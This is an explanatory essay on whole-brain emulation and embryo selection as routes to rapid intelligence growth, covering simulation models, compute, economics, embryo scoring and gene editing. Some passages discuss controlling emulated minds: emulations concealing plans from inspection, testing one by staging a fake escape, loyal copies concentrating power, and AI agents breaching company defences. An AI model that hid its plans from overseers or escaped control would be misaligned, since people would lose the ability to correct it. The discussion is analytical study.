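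Mistakes in the rules might also take a long time to show. Lack of sleep and some common drugs impair people's memory while leaving them able to talk and reason. Similarly, an emulation with slightly wrong rules could pass every hour-long test and still become less like the original person over weeks. Researchers would have to run it for weeks of simulated time to detect the change.

Learning matters even more if the first human emulations are generic rather than copies of particular people, as Schons expects. He thinks researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough, which would lose each person's memories and personality. Such a brain would presumably also lack a trained scientist's knowledge. Somebody would have to teach it, which is possible only if its synapses change as real ones do.

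### The models that run today

According to Schons, an emulation must include at least the brain's wiring, realistic neural activity, the effects of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and synapses that change with use. No existing model has all four.

The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. The body moves through a virtual liquid, and what it senses there affects the neurons, which drive the muscles. The model worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does, but this is the only behaviour it reproduces. Its builders had electrical measurements for only five representative neurons. They estimated the properties of the others by grouping them by function, then adjusted the synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from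 real worms.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach in 2024, modelling almost the whole fruit fly brain with very simple neurons. (Philip Shiu, the paper's first author, also co-wrote the 2025 report.) The model contains more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the fly connectome. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, a strength that applies to every synapse. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

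With that single adjustment, the model correctly predicted 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, most of them about which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae. This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal. But the successes concern short chains of events that begin with a known sensation. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no body and cannot learn.

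For mice, detailed models cover only parts of the brain. One from the Allen Institute in Seattle represents a column of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The team had no wiring map, so it estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and such scans are far too coarse to show single cells. It gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The result shows that a supercomputer can handle that many simple neurons, but it is almost no evidence of how close anyone is to emulating a person. The fly model is much nearer to being an emulation, although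 it has less than 1/600,000 as many neurons.

### The "uploaded" fly

In 2026 a claim that someone had "uploaded" a fruit fly led to a dispute. The published fly models show why such a claim needs careful checking, even when the simulated fly walks and grooms convincingly.

A video of a virtual fly walking doesn't show whether a brain model is controlling its steps. Researchers have built detailed virtual fly bodies that walk, fly and follow scent trails. In one of the best, the body is controlled by an artificial neural network, which learned by trial and error and by imitating recordings of real flies. None of that skill comes from a fly's brain. If somebody connects a brain model to a trained controller like this, the brain model may supply only a signal to start walking or grooming, while the controller works out every step. A better test than watching a video would be to change the wiring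 in the brain model and check whether the behaviour changes as it does in real flies with the same alteration.

"Uploaded" also implies that a particular fly now exists in the computer. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a lasting preference for turning left or right. To show that a model had preserved these habits, researchers would need to study the fly before slicing its brain. Datasets that include both the brain activity and the wiring of the same animal are exceptionally rare, and the Berkeley model, with its single adjusted number and fixed synapses, isn't designed to reproduce an individual fly.

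### Computing power for one human emulation

Memory is likely to limit the hardware more than processing speed. Schons estimates that a human brain model made of the simplest simulated neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes, or 6 to 18 bytes for each of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. A fair range for one human emulation running in real time is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Schons's own figure is 20,000.

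The 2025 report supports the memory figure but not the figure for calculation. It puts a mouse neuron at 15 to 30 kilobytes, and 86 billion neurons of that size would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. It also allows each neuron up to 4 million operations a second. At that rate, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for a human brain, and memory would indeed be the limit. Schons's essay gives a total about thirty times higher, some 10 quintillion operations a second. An H100 manages about 67 trillion a second in ordinary arithmetic, so this would take around 150,000 chips. (They are several times faster at the dense matrix calculations used in AI, but a brain's scattered connections don't fit that pattern well.)

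Much of this difference could come from how often the program updates each synapse. Brain simulations commonly advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A program that updated every synapse at every step would update each one 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the human cortex typically fire only one to four times a second. A more efficient program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and then calculates how the synapse has changed since its last update. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips assumes a program of this kind that runs efficiently across thousands of chips.

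It also assumes that the chips don't spend most of their time waiting for each other. In the Fudan simulation, that waiting was the main reason it ran so slowly, and it took up most of the chips' time. The same delays would limit any attempt to run an emulation faster than a living brain, and therefore how many emulated people a given number of chips could support.

The range could be much too low if simple neuron models prove inadequate. Synapses that learn need extra stored values, such as a record of their recent activity. If these values doubled the memory required, one emulation would need 25,000 to 75,000 chips. Neuron models as detailed as those in BAAIWorm would need far more, and nobody will know whether that much detail is necessary until a simpler model of some small animal succeeds or fails.

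## What would follow if emulated people could be run and copied

A working emulation would at first have ordinary human limits. An emulated chemist would know what the original chemist knew, make the same sorts of mistake and need as much thought to solve a problem. One such chemist would change very little. The case for a runaway rests on people being able to run an emulation faster, copy it and edit it, which they can't do with a brain.

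### Speed, copying and editing

Although electronic parts work far faster than neurons, an emulation might not think thousands of times faster than a person, because its chips have to stay synchronized. Simulations usually advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step at real speed and 20 at five times real speed. Spread over 20,000 H100s, the arithmetic for the neurons takes about 11 microseconds a step, which at fivefold speed leaves 9 for everything else, including passing signals between chips. At ten times real speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, less than the arithmetic alone takes. Five times real speed is therefore about the limit for that hardware, which would still be 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation ran.

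Chips designed to run emulations could do better. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, probably up to a million times human speed or more. He also assumes that a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a person, so it would live through 83 years in a month. The length of a cycle depends heavily on which figure is right. People could probably still follow researchers who worked at five times their own speed. Researchers working a thousand times faster could do more than five years of thinking in a weekend, but not five years of experiments.

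Copying would be useful whatever speed emulations ran at. Training a good physicist takes decades, but once one has been emulated, making another only requires copying a very large file. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how an owner could save an emulation when it is rested and fully absorbed in its work, then start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of under an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. A thousand copies of one physicist would also share her blind spots, so they would probably duplicate more of each other's work than a thousand different physicists would, which would lower λ in the growth test.

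Editing is the most powerful of the three and the least certain. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, then starting the next round from those that perform best. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the experimenters would delete the copies that did not improve. This would give emulation what Chalmers thought it lacked, a method that people can extend to make more intelligent minds. Hanson doubts that editing would achieve much. He assumes that brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, apart from a limited set of small changes. Trials would also take time. If memory damage shows up only after ten weeks of simulated life, each round of testing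 takes two weeks at five times normal speed.

Emulated engineers who reduced the computing power each emulation needs could run more copies of themselves, which is the feedback the growth test requires. Nobody has the data to estimate r for this work. The savings would also run out eventually, because an emulation has to preserve the brain's internal causes in some detail. Speed and copying could therefore produce a large burst of progress, but to continue beyond it, the emulations would need to become cleverer, design some other kind of mind, or keep acquiring more hardware.

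### How many people the world's chips could run

Forecasts made for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the middle of the range given earlier, this stock could run about 2,000 emulated people in real time. The table also shows what would happen if each emulation needed fewer chips, assuming that a chip costs about $2 an hour.

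| Chips per emulation | Emulations on all 40 million chips | Emulations on 1% of the chips | Cost per hour for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
| 200 (a hundredfold fall) | 200,000 | 2,000 | $400 |
| 1 (a 20,000-fold fall) | 40 million | 400,000 | $2 |

The 2,000 emulations in the first row would hardly affect science as a whole. Even if they ran at five times real speed and never slept, they would work about as many hours as 44,000 people with ordinary jobs, or about half a per cent of the world's roughly nine million researchers.

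Emulated people could matter more if they were all copies of the best people in one field. Tom Davidson guessed that fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest innovations in AI, and 2,000 copies would be twenty times as many. If the copies often got in each other's way, so that λ was 0.5, progress would still be about 4.5 times as fast. But in the first row of the table they would occupy every AI chip in the world, leaving none for experiments. If each copy needed only a hundredth as much computing power, the same 2,000 would need 1 per cent of the chips. Freeing the rest for experiments would matter more for research than being able to run 200,000 copies.

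Running an emulation for an hour would then cost $400. At five times human speed, that is $80 per hour of work, in the range of what a highly paid professional costs. If computing power per dollar improved by 40 per cent a year, the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in about 14 years and 20,000-fold in about 29.

Engineers might be able to take a short cut by training an ordinary neural network to imitate an emulation, or parts of it, and running the network instead. The network may reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour well but not how the person's beliefs would change over a year. By the standard of the 2008 roadmap, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it could lose the memories and character for which the person was chosen.

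### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, has worked out in most detail the economic consequences of cheap emulations, which he calls "ems". An employer could train one worker and copy it as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run. The copies would compete with one another, so wages would fall. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful small changes are known, nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. Biological humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned shares or property would get rich quickly.

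Emulations would speed up growth by ending a shortage of labour. Hanson argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that factories today can make machines quickly, but skilled workers to use them take a long time to grow up, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Suppose that output depends on machines and labour, and that machines contribute a third. Doubling the machines alone then raises output by only 26 per cent, while doubling both doubles it. If factories could make the workers too, people could keep reinvesting the output in more of both, without diminishing returns, until land or raw materials ran short. Until then, growth would need hardly any new technology and no minds cleverer than ours.

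Hanson estimates that an economy of emulated people would double every few weeks. He reaches this estimate in two ways, from the time today's factories need to produce their own mass in goods and from a historical pattern. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and another 67 times faster with industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

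He thinks the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. To biological humans this would look like a singularity, because the economy would double again before any parliament could debate a law. It would not look like one to the emulations. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, a monthly doubling would take 83 years of their own time, which is slower growth than ours.

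The scenario requires cheap emulations, competitive and lightly regulated markets, and that nobody has found a way to redesign minds thoroughly. Ordinary AI must also be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, or demand for emulated labour would not last long. This last assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2016, now that AI does a large share of the work at AI companies and nobody has emulated a worm. A 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor listed a related assumption, that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, among the most uncertain. Hanson's partial defence, in *Alexander on Age of Em* on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that his expertise is in what would follow if cheap emulations came next, and that he claims less about how likely that is.

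### Could an economy double every month?

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks the economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He adds that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which infrastructure bottleneck couldn't be doubled in a year, however much technology progressed.

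Caplan's list is vague, but Yudkowsky's question shifts the burden of proof rather far. An economy can double only as fast as its slowest essential part. Some factories may well produce their own mass in weeks, but chip factories take years to build, and emulations couldn't exist without chips. Emulated engineers might find ways to build chip factories faster, but Hanson's two estimates don't show that they would. The historical pattern rests on two transitions, one of them in prehistory.

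The mechanism has better support. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate and reduce labour's share of income. They are less sure than Hanson about wages, which could rise or fall depending on factors such as the scarcity of natural resources. Hanson's older formal model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also gives a much more cautious estimate of speed. Machines first make human workers more productive and later replace them, after which wages fall as fast as computer prices. Growth then approaches the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40 per cent a year. The economy would double about every two years, faster than any large economy has grown, but governments would have some time to act.

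### Is a human mind easier to control?

An emulation's advantage over an unfamiliar kind of AI is that it would want the sorts of things people want, and others could talk to, bargain with and persuade it. Families, employers and courts have long experience of dealing with minds like that.

The same experience shows that people lie, change sides and abuse power. An emulation copied a thousand times, or running far faster than everyone it had known, would be in a situation no human has ever faced, so its good character in ordinary life would be weak evidence of how it would behave. Its wiring would also be no easier to understand than a brain's. Engineers could record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living brain, but they would still have to work out what the activity meant. Current AI models, by contrast, write out much of their reasoning in words. Hanson suggests that emulations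 could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This might expose a passing thought, but it would be unlikely to reveal a plan that an emulation was deliberately not thinking about.

The emulation might also differ from the person who agreed to the scan. A slightly wrong model could produce somebody recognisable but with impaired judgement, as if permanently drugged. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from many brains. There would be no original to compare these with, and researchers would need to test whether they had human motives.

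Emulations may not keep human motives, either. Caplan expects owners to choose the most robot-like people to emulate, which would make emulations safer for everyone else and only modestly different from AI. If owners chose ordinary people, he thinks conflict would be likely, because fast emulations would pass through many generations while humans passed through one. If each generation of 30 subjective years carried a 0.1 per cent risk of war with biological humans, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would pass through 1,000 generations in 30 calendar years, and the risk over that time would be 63 per cent. Over the year or two that Hanson expects the era to last, it would be no more than about 6 per cent. Both figures assume that the risk grows with subjective time, which is doubtful where a war would need ships or factories.

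Competition could change the emulations further. Where wages barely cover running costs, a small gain in productivity is enough to displace rivals, so owners would face pressure to adopt edits that raised output even if they also raised the risk of insanity or altered values. Bostrom had described a bad outcome of this kind, the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. According to Shulman, the fear is that unrestrained competition would largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also calls emulation an unstable resting point, but says it might help people build safe AI.

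### Power for whoever owns the first copies

Copying could also give a few people far more control than anyone has now. A ruler today depends on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order. Shulman describes how an owner of emulations could avoid this by testing one exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software, until its loyalties are clear. Copies of that saved state would then staff the army, the police and the civil service, perhaps with one copy for every resident. After a short period of work, each would be replaced by a fresh copy, before its experiences could change its mind.

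Shulman calls a group of copies willing to die for shared aims a "superorganism". He imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-interested citizens of an ordinary country would refuse a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would treat the losses as routine deletion and replacement, since it could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware. The copies' reliability could also have good uses. Two hostile states could let joint teams of their copies inspect everything on both sides, and reset the teams regularly so that neither state learned the other's military secrets. Shulman thinks that superorganisms could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime, and that the technology favours neither.

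How concentrated this power would be at first depends on which ingredient arrives last. If it is computing power, Hanson expects a broad transition that people can see coming, because the price falls gradually and many groups can take part. If it is scanning, people would still see it coming, but few would take part. If it is the model of how brain cells work, the transition would be narrow and unexpected. Scans and cheap chips would already exist, so the first group with a good model could quickly go from no emulations to very many. Setting the model's unknown values looks harder than scanning, so this last case deserves to be taken seriously, especially if the modelling takes several decades and chips get much cheaper meanwhile.

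Publishing the methods would spread the power more widely, and Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour doing so. Their argument depends on whether people can secure the machines that run emulations. If they can, openness makes the technology safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make things worse, because anyone who stole a copy could run, coerce or sell it. In 2026, AI agents broke through the defences of several companies, which counts against the assumption that these machines can be secured.

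### What the copies would be owed

If emulations have moral standing, many ways of controlling them are wrong. Caplan sees no reason why a simulation should be conscious, and if it isn't, the copies can't be harmed. But an emulation preserves the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour, so the case that it is conscious is stronger than the case for a chatbot that only talks about its feelings. The question will come up with emulated animals before anyone emulates a human. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of these animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real ones.

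*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates the conflict between safety and ethical treatment with an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers build her from scans of thousands of volunteers, and millions of subjective years pass before she thinks coherently. To test whether she is safe, they let her believe that she has escaped, offer her chances to copy herself or attack people, and erase her memory and adjust her mind whenever she chooses badly. They watch her constantly and delete many versions of her. These steps are all sensible precautions with a dangerous system but would be grave wrongs if done to a human. Bradley and Saad count ten such wrongs, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction.

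Emma's makers might plead self-defence, but they created the danger themselves and deleted many versions of her that threatened nobody. They might also give her a pleasant life afterwards, but Bradley and Saad reply that a later kindness doesn't undo a wrong, and that one copy's happiness doesn't help another that has already been deleted. They argue that making an emulation both safe and well treated would be extremely hard, though they don't claim it is impossible, and they recommend waiting until someone has shown how to do it.

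Rights for the copies would limit what their owners could do. An emulation that could refuse deletion would be useless for Shulman's loyal police force, and one that could demand a wage would be less tempting to steal. Hanson thinks competition would remove most of the profit from slavery anyway, since free emulations would already be working for little more than their running costs. But that competition would come too late to protect the first copies. Voting rights would be harder to grant. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could win an election by copying a supporter. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed instead, which would require intrusive monitoring.

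## Engineered humans: embryo selection and gene editing

Several American companies already sell embryo selection, the first step of the biological route. They rank the embryos from a couple's IVF treatment (in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body) by predicted intelligence, and the couple chooses which one to implant. The expected gain is a few IQ points. Much larger gains would need eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, or safe editing of many genes at once, and neither yet works in humans. Even then, the children would need about two decades to grow up before they could do research.

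### What a polygenic score predicts

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for them by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They then build a polygenic score, which counts the relevant variants in a person's genome and weights each one by how strongly it correlates with the trait. A variant that has no effect can still have a large weight if people usually inherit it with one that does.

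Scores also pick up differences that aren't genetic. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* notes that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A child's score also partly reflects the parents' genes, which influence the kind of home they provide. Embryos from one couple have the same parents and ancestry, so this part of a score's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. For this reason, Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* considers tests on siblings especially important for companies that sell embryo selection. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants, who are mostly European.

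An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about 95 per cent of people score between 70 and 130. IQ predicts success at school and in many jobs fairly well, but it doesn't measure an absolute amount of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as clever as someone with an IQ of 70, and an IQ of 250 has no clear meaning because there is nobody to compare such a person with. The tests also leave out much of what researchers need, such as persistence, originality and accumulated knowledge.

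### Choosing the best of n embryos

Three numbers determine the average gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one:

gain = σ · ρ · E(n)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among one couple's possible children, and ρ (rho) is the accuracy of the score, measured by its correlation with that genetic part among siblings. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the average.

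Siblings differ because each receives a random half of each parent's genes. The variance of IQ, the square of its standard deviation, is 225. If genes account for half of it, the genetic variance is 112.5. In a simple model, half of the genetic variance lies within families, so σ is the square root of 56.25, or 7.5. If genes accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in IQ, σ would be about 9.5. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The top scorer of ten therefore has a score 1.54 standard deviations above the family average, on average. Its genetic value is only ρ times as far above the family average, because part of its lead in score is error.

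If the score predicted genetic value perfectly, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 IQ points. If the score correlates only 0.3 with genetic value, the gain falls to about 3.5 points.

Most of the disagreement between the two best-known estimates comes from ρ. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the possible effects before any good score existed. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated ten million couples using a spread of 7.5 points and found a gain of 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos. They assumed that the score captures the whole genetic influence.

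Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, instead used a real score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated the children each pair could produce, and compared the top scorer with the average. The gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from an IVF cycle. The formula gives nearly the same result, since 4.3 per cent of the variance corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3.

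A better score would help much more than extra embryos. The gain is proportional to ρ, but E(n) rises so slowly that a thousand embryos would give only about twice the gain of ten. IVF also loses some of the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, models these losses for two groups of patients. The best score available in 2016 would ideally have gained about 3 points from ten embryos, but the modelled gain is only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

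All these figures are averages, and the result for one child could be very different. Karavani and colleagues give an example with average parents, ten embryos and a score more than three times as good as their own. The selected child has an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below 100. They also studied 28 real families with nearly ten adult children each, using a score for height, which was far more accurate than the one for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

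### What the companies claim

In 2019 Shai Carmi, a senior researcher on that study, said bigger gains for IQ might be possible "in 20 years or so", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. Within seven years, companies were claiming such gains. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, whose backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a score that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

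Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026), citing the company's white paper, explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scorers of ten embryos. But few parents would otherwise choose the lowest. The gain over an average embryo is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos, and falls to about 5 with five.

Nucleus rightly tested the score on siblings, about 40,000 of them. It reports that the score accounts for 19 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of the test they took. That test was a short set of verbal and numerical questions from UK Biobank, a British health study, and is a rough substitute for a full IQ test. If the 19 per cent is correct, choosing the sibling with the higher score would identify the more able of two siblings about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50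 per cent by chance.

The claim warrants caution. Karavani and colleagues expected that a gain of 7 points from ten embryos would take a study of about ten million people, while Nucleus's white paper cites data on about 500,000. Better statistics and the use of related traits, such as years of education, might explain part of the difference. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis from The Infinitesimal, estimates that an ideal score of this type could achieve a gain of at most about 6 points. Nucleus's figure is only slightly above that limit, so the company may be exaggerating by less than its headline suggests.

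| Estimate | Sells the test? | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with a perfect score | No | 8.7 (from the formula) | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, with a real score from 2019 | No | 2.5 | 3 |
| The Infinitesimal, with an ideal score of the present type | No | Not given | 6 |
| Nucleus, with its 2026 score | Yes | 5 | 7 |

Other companies sell similar predictions. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, Heliospect was the first to offer selection specifically for enhancement, with a gain of 3 to 7 points. Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. The paper behind its score, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), used two groups of siblings and acknowledges that researchers still dispute how to interpret such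 scores.

Doctors' organisations remain unconvinced by polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that it is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided.

Selecting for IQ can also change other traits. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with a greater risk of autism and anorexia but a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Parents can select for several traits at once, but the gain in each is smaller. With four unrelated traits of equal weight, the gain in each is half what it would be if parents selected for that trait alone.

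Even if Nucleus is right, the effect on science would be modest. Suppose a tenth of all parents chose the best of ten embryos and their children gained 7 IQ points. Those children would be about four times as likely as usual to have an IQ above 145, and the total number of such people in that generation would rise by about a third. Uptake today is much lower. City News Service's *Super babies* cites an estimate that hundreds of children worldwide had been born after this kind of screening, for disease or other traits, as of 2025. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

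### Several generations in a dish

Eggs made from stem cells would remove two limits on selection. Couples could have hundreds of embryos to choose from instead of five or ten. With a ρ of about 0.6, which is what Nucleus's claim implies if σ is 7.5, the best of 500 would gain about 14 points. Larger gains would come from repeating the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman described this idea, called iterated embryo selection, in 2009. It has four steps:

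1. Scientists score a number of embryos and pick the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. They cross the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the changes add up to a large one.

If each round starts from the best of ten embryos from several couples, the next round's average starts at that higher level. Ten rounds would take about five years, while ten ordinary human generations take at least 250. The total gain would be 35 points at 3.5 points a round, or 70 at 7. The real totals would be lower, because each round leaves less genetic variation for the next. The score would also become less accurate, since repeated crossing separates the variants it counts from the ones that affect the trait.

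Animal breeding provides some support for the idea. Karavani and colleagues report that cattle breeders owe most of their recent success to shorter generations, because they can now judge a bull by its genes at birth instead of waiting. But selecting for production and growth has also caused serious health problems in dairy cows and meat chickens.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. In 2016 a Japanese team grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and obtained fertile pups, although few of the embryos survived to birth. In 2018 another Japanese team turned human stem cells into the early cells from which eggs develop, but not into eggs. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of women's skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. Most of the embryos soon stopped growing, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying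 to turn blood cells into human eggs. An older forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection*, was that the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm would come in the 2030s.

That birth would be only a start, because iterated selection needs cells to go through the whole cycle many times without damage. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the process also needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couple who raised them, though more closely related to one another. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* includes a guess that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. A government or company could then spread that cost over thousands of children.

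### Editing many variants at once

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on a lucky combination. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair system changes it there. *Embryo Editing* describes some advantages over selection. Doctors could edit only the embryo they meant to implant, and if it failed, they could edit another instead of settling for one with a lower score. The gain also wouldn't depend on E(n), which rises slowly.

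But scientists mostly don't know which variants to edit. Embryo selection can use variants that are merely inherited along with the ones that affect a trait, but editing those variants achieves nothing. Suppose that one in four of the edited variants affects intelligence, and that each of those edits adds 0.2 IQ points. A hundred edits would then add 5 points, less than Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos.

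Each edit also carries a risk, because CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place or damages the chromosome at the intended site. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, an embryo would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding serious harm from a hundred edits. A variant that raises IQ may also affect the heart, the immune system or mental health, and nobody has studied most of these effects closely enough to rule out a problem.

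A more cautious proposal is to correct rare harmful mutations, which everyone carries. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to a book by Bostrom, calls this "spell-checking". Rare variants may matter a great deal. Karavani and colleagues cite a study that attributes more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to variants that current large studies miss. But the effects of rare variants are hard to measure because few people carry any one of them.

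The largest promised gains depend on predictions far outside the range of living people. A score adds up small effects that researchers have measured in people with ordinary combinations of variants. Nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in someone who had nearly all the favourable ones. Such a person's brain might hit a physical limit or develop badly. Data from ordinary people can't fully solve this problem, which also affects iterated selection.

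Cloning a gifted scientist would avoid the need for a score, but on average the clone would be less able than the original, because part of the scientist's ability came from upbringing and luck. Cloning also fails Chalmers's test of an extendible method, since copying the most able person alive doesn't show how to make a more able one.

### Is there a loop?

Enhanced people could become geneticists and improve the methods that produced them. For progress to keep accelerating this way, each generation would have to add a lot to the research used to enhance the next. Embryo selection adds very little. In the example above, it increased the number of people with an IQ over 145 by about a third in one generation. Even if research effort rose by the same proportion, it would grow by only a little over 1 per cent a year over 25 years. The chip industry increased its research effort by about 7 per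 cent a year between 1971 and 2014 just by spending more.

Iterated selection could produce a much larger jump. The normal curve, which is unreliable at such extremes, implies that about 12,000 people alive today have an IQ of 170 or more. A programme that raised the IQ of 100,000 children by 70 points would produce several times as many such people in one generation. They might make extraordinary discoveries, and some writers hope they would make AI safer. But they would think at ordinary human speed and would have to wait as long as everyone else for experiments to finish.

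Engineered humans would also arrive late. If the first birth from stem-cell eggs came in 2035 and ten rounds of selection followed immediately, the children would be born around 2041 and begin research in the mid-2060s. Iterated selection speeds up breeding but not childhood, so each cycle of the loop still takes 20 to 25 years. At that pace, even an accelerating loop can take more than a century to complete ten doublings.

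Scientists could shorten the wait by continuing to breed embryos in the laboratory while the first children grew up, but they wouldn't know whether the score still worked. Tests at age ten would give some indication of a child's adult ability, but little of how well the child would do research or what health problems might come later. Researchers would therefore have to wait for each generation to grow up, or risk spending many rounds raising a score that no longer predicted intelligence.

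Researchers would eventually run out of useful existing variants as well. They would then need to invent new ones, which requires understanding how genes build a brain. If enhanced scientists worked that out, the loop could become stronger, but each test of a new design would still involve raising a child.

### Time to react, and the laws so far

The long gap between human generations gives society far more control over genetic enhancement than over self-improving AI. Most democracies would hold at least four or five general elections between one generation of enhanced researchers and the next, while Anthropic's experimental waiting period between AI models lasts 14 days. Teachers, doctors and the children themselves would also notice unusual results long before the children could do research.

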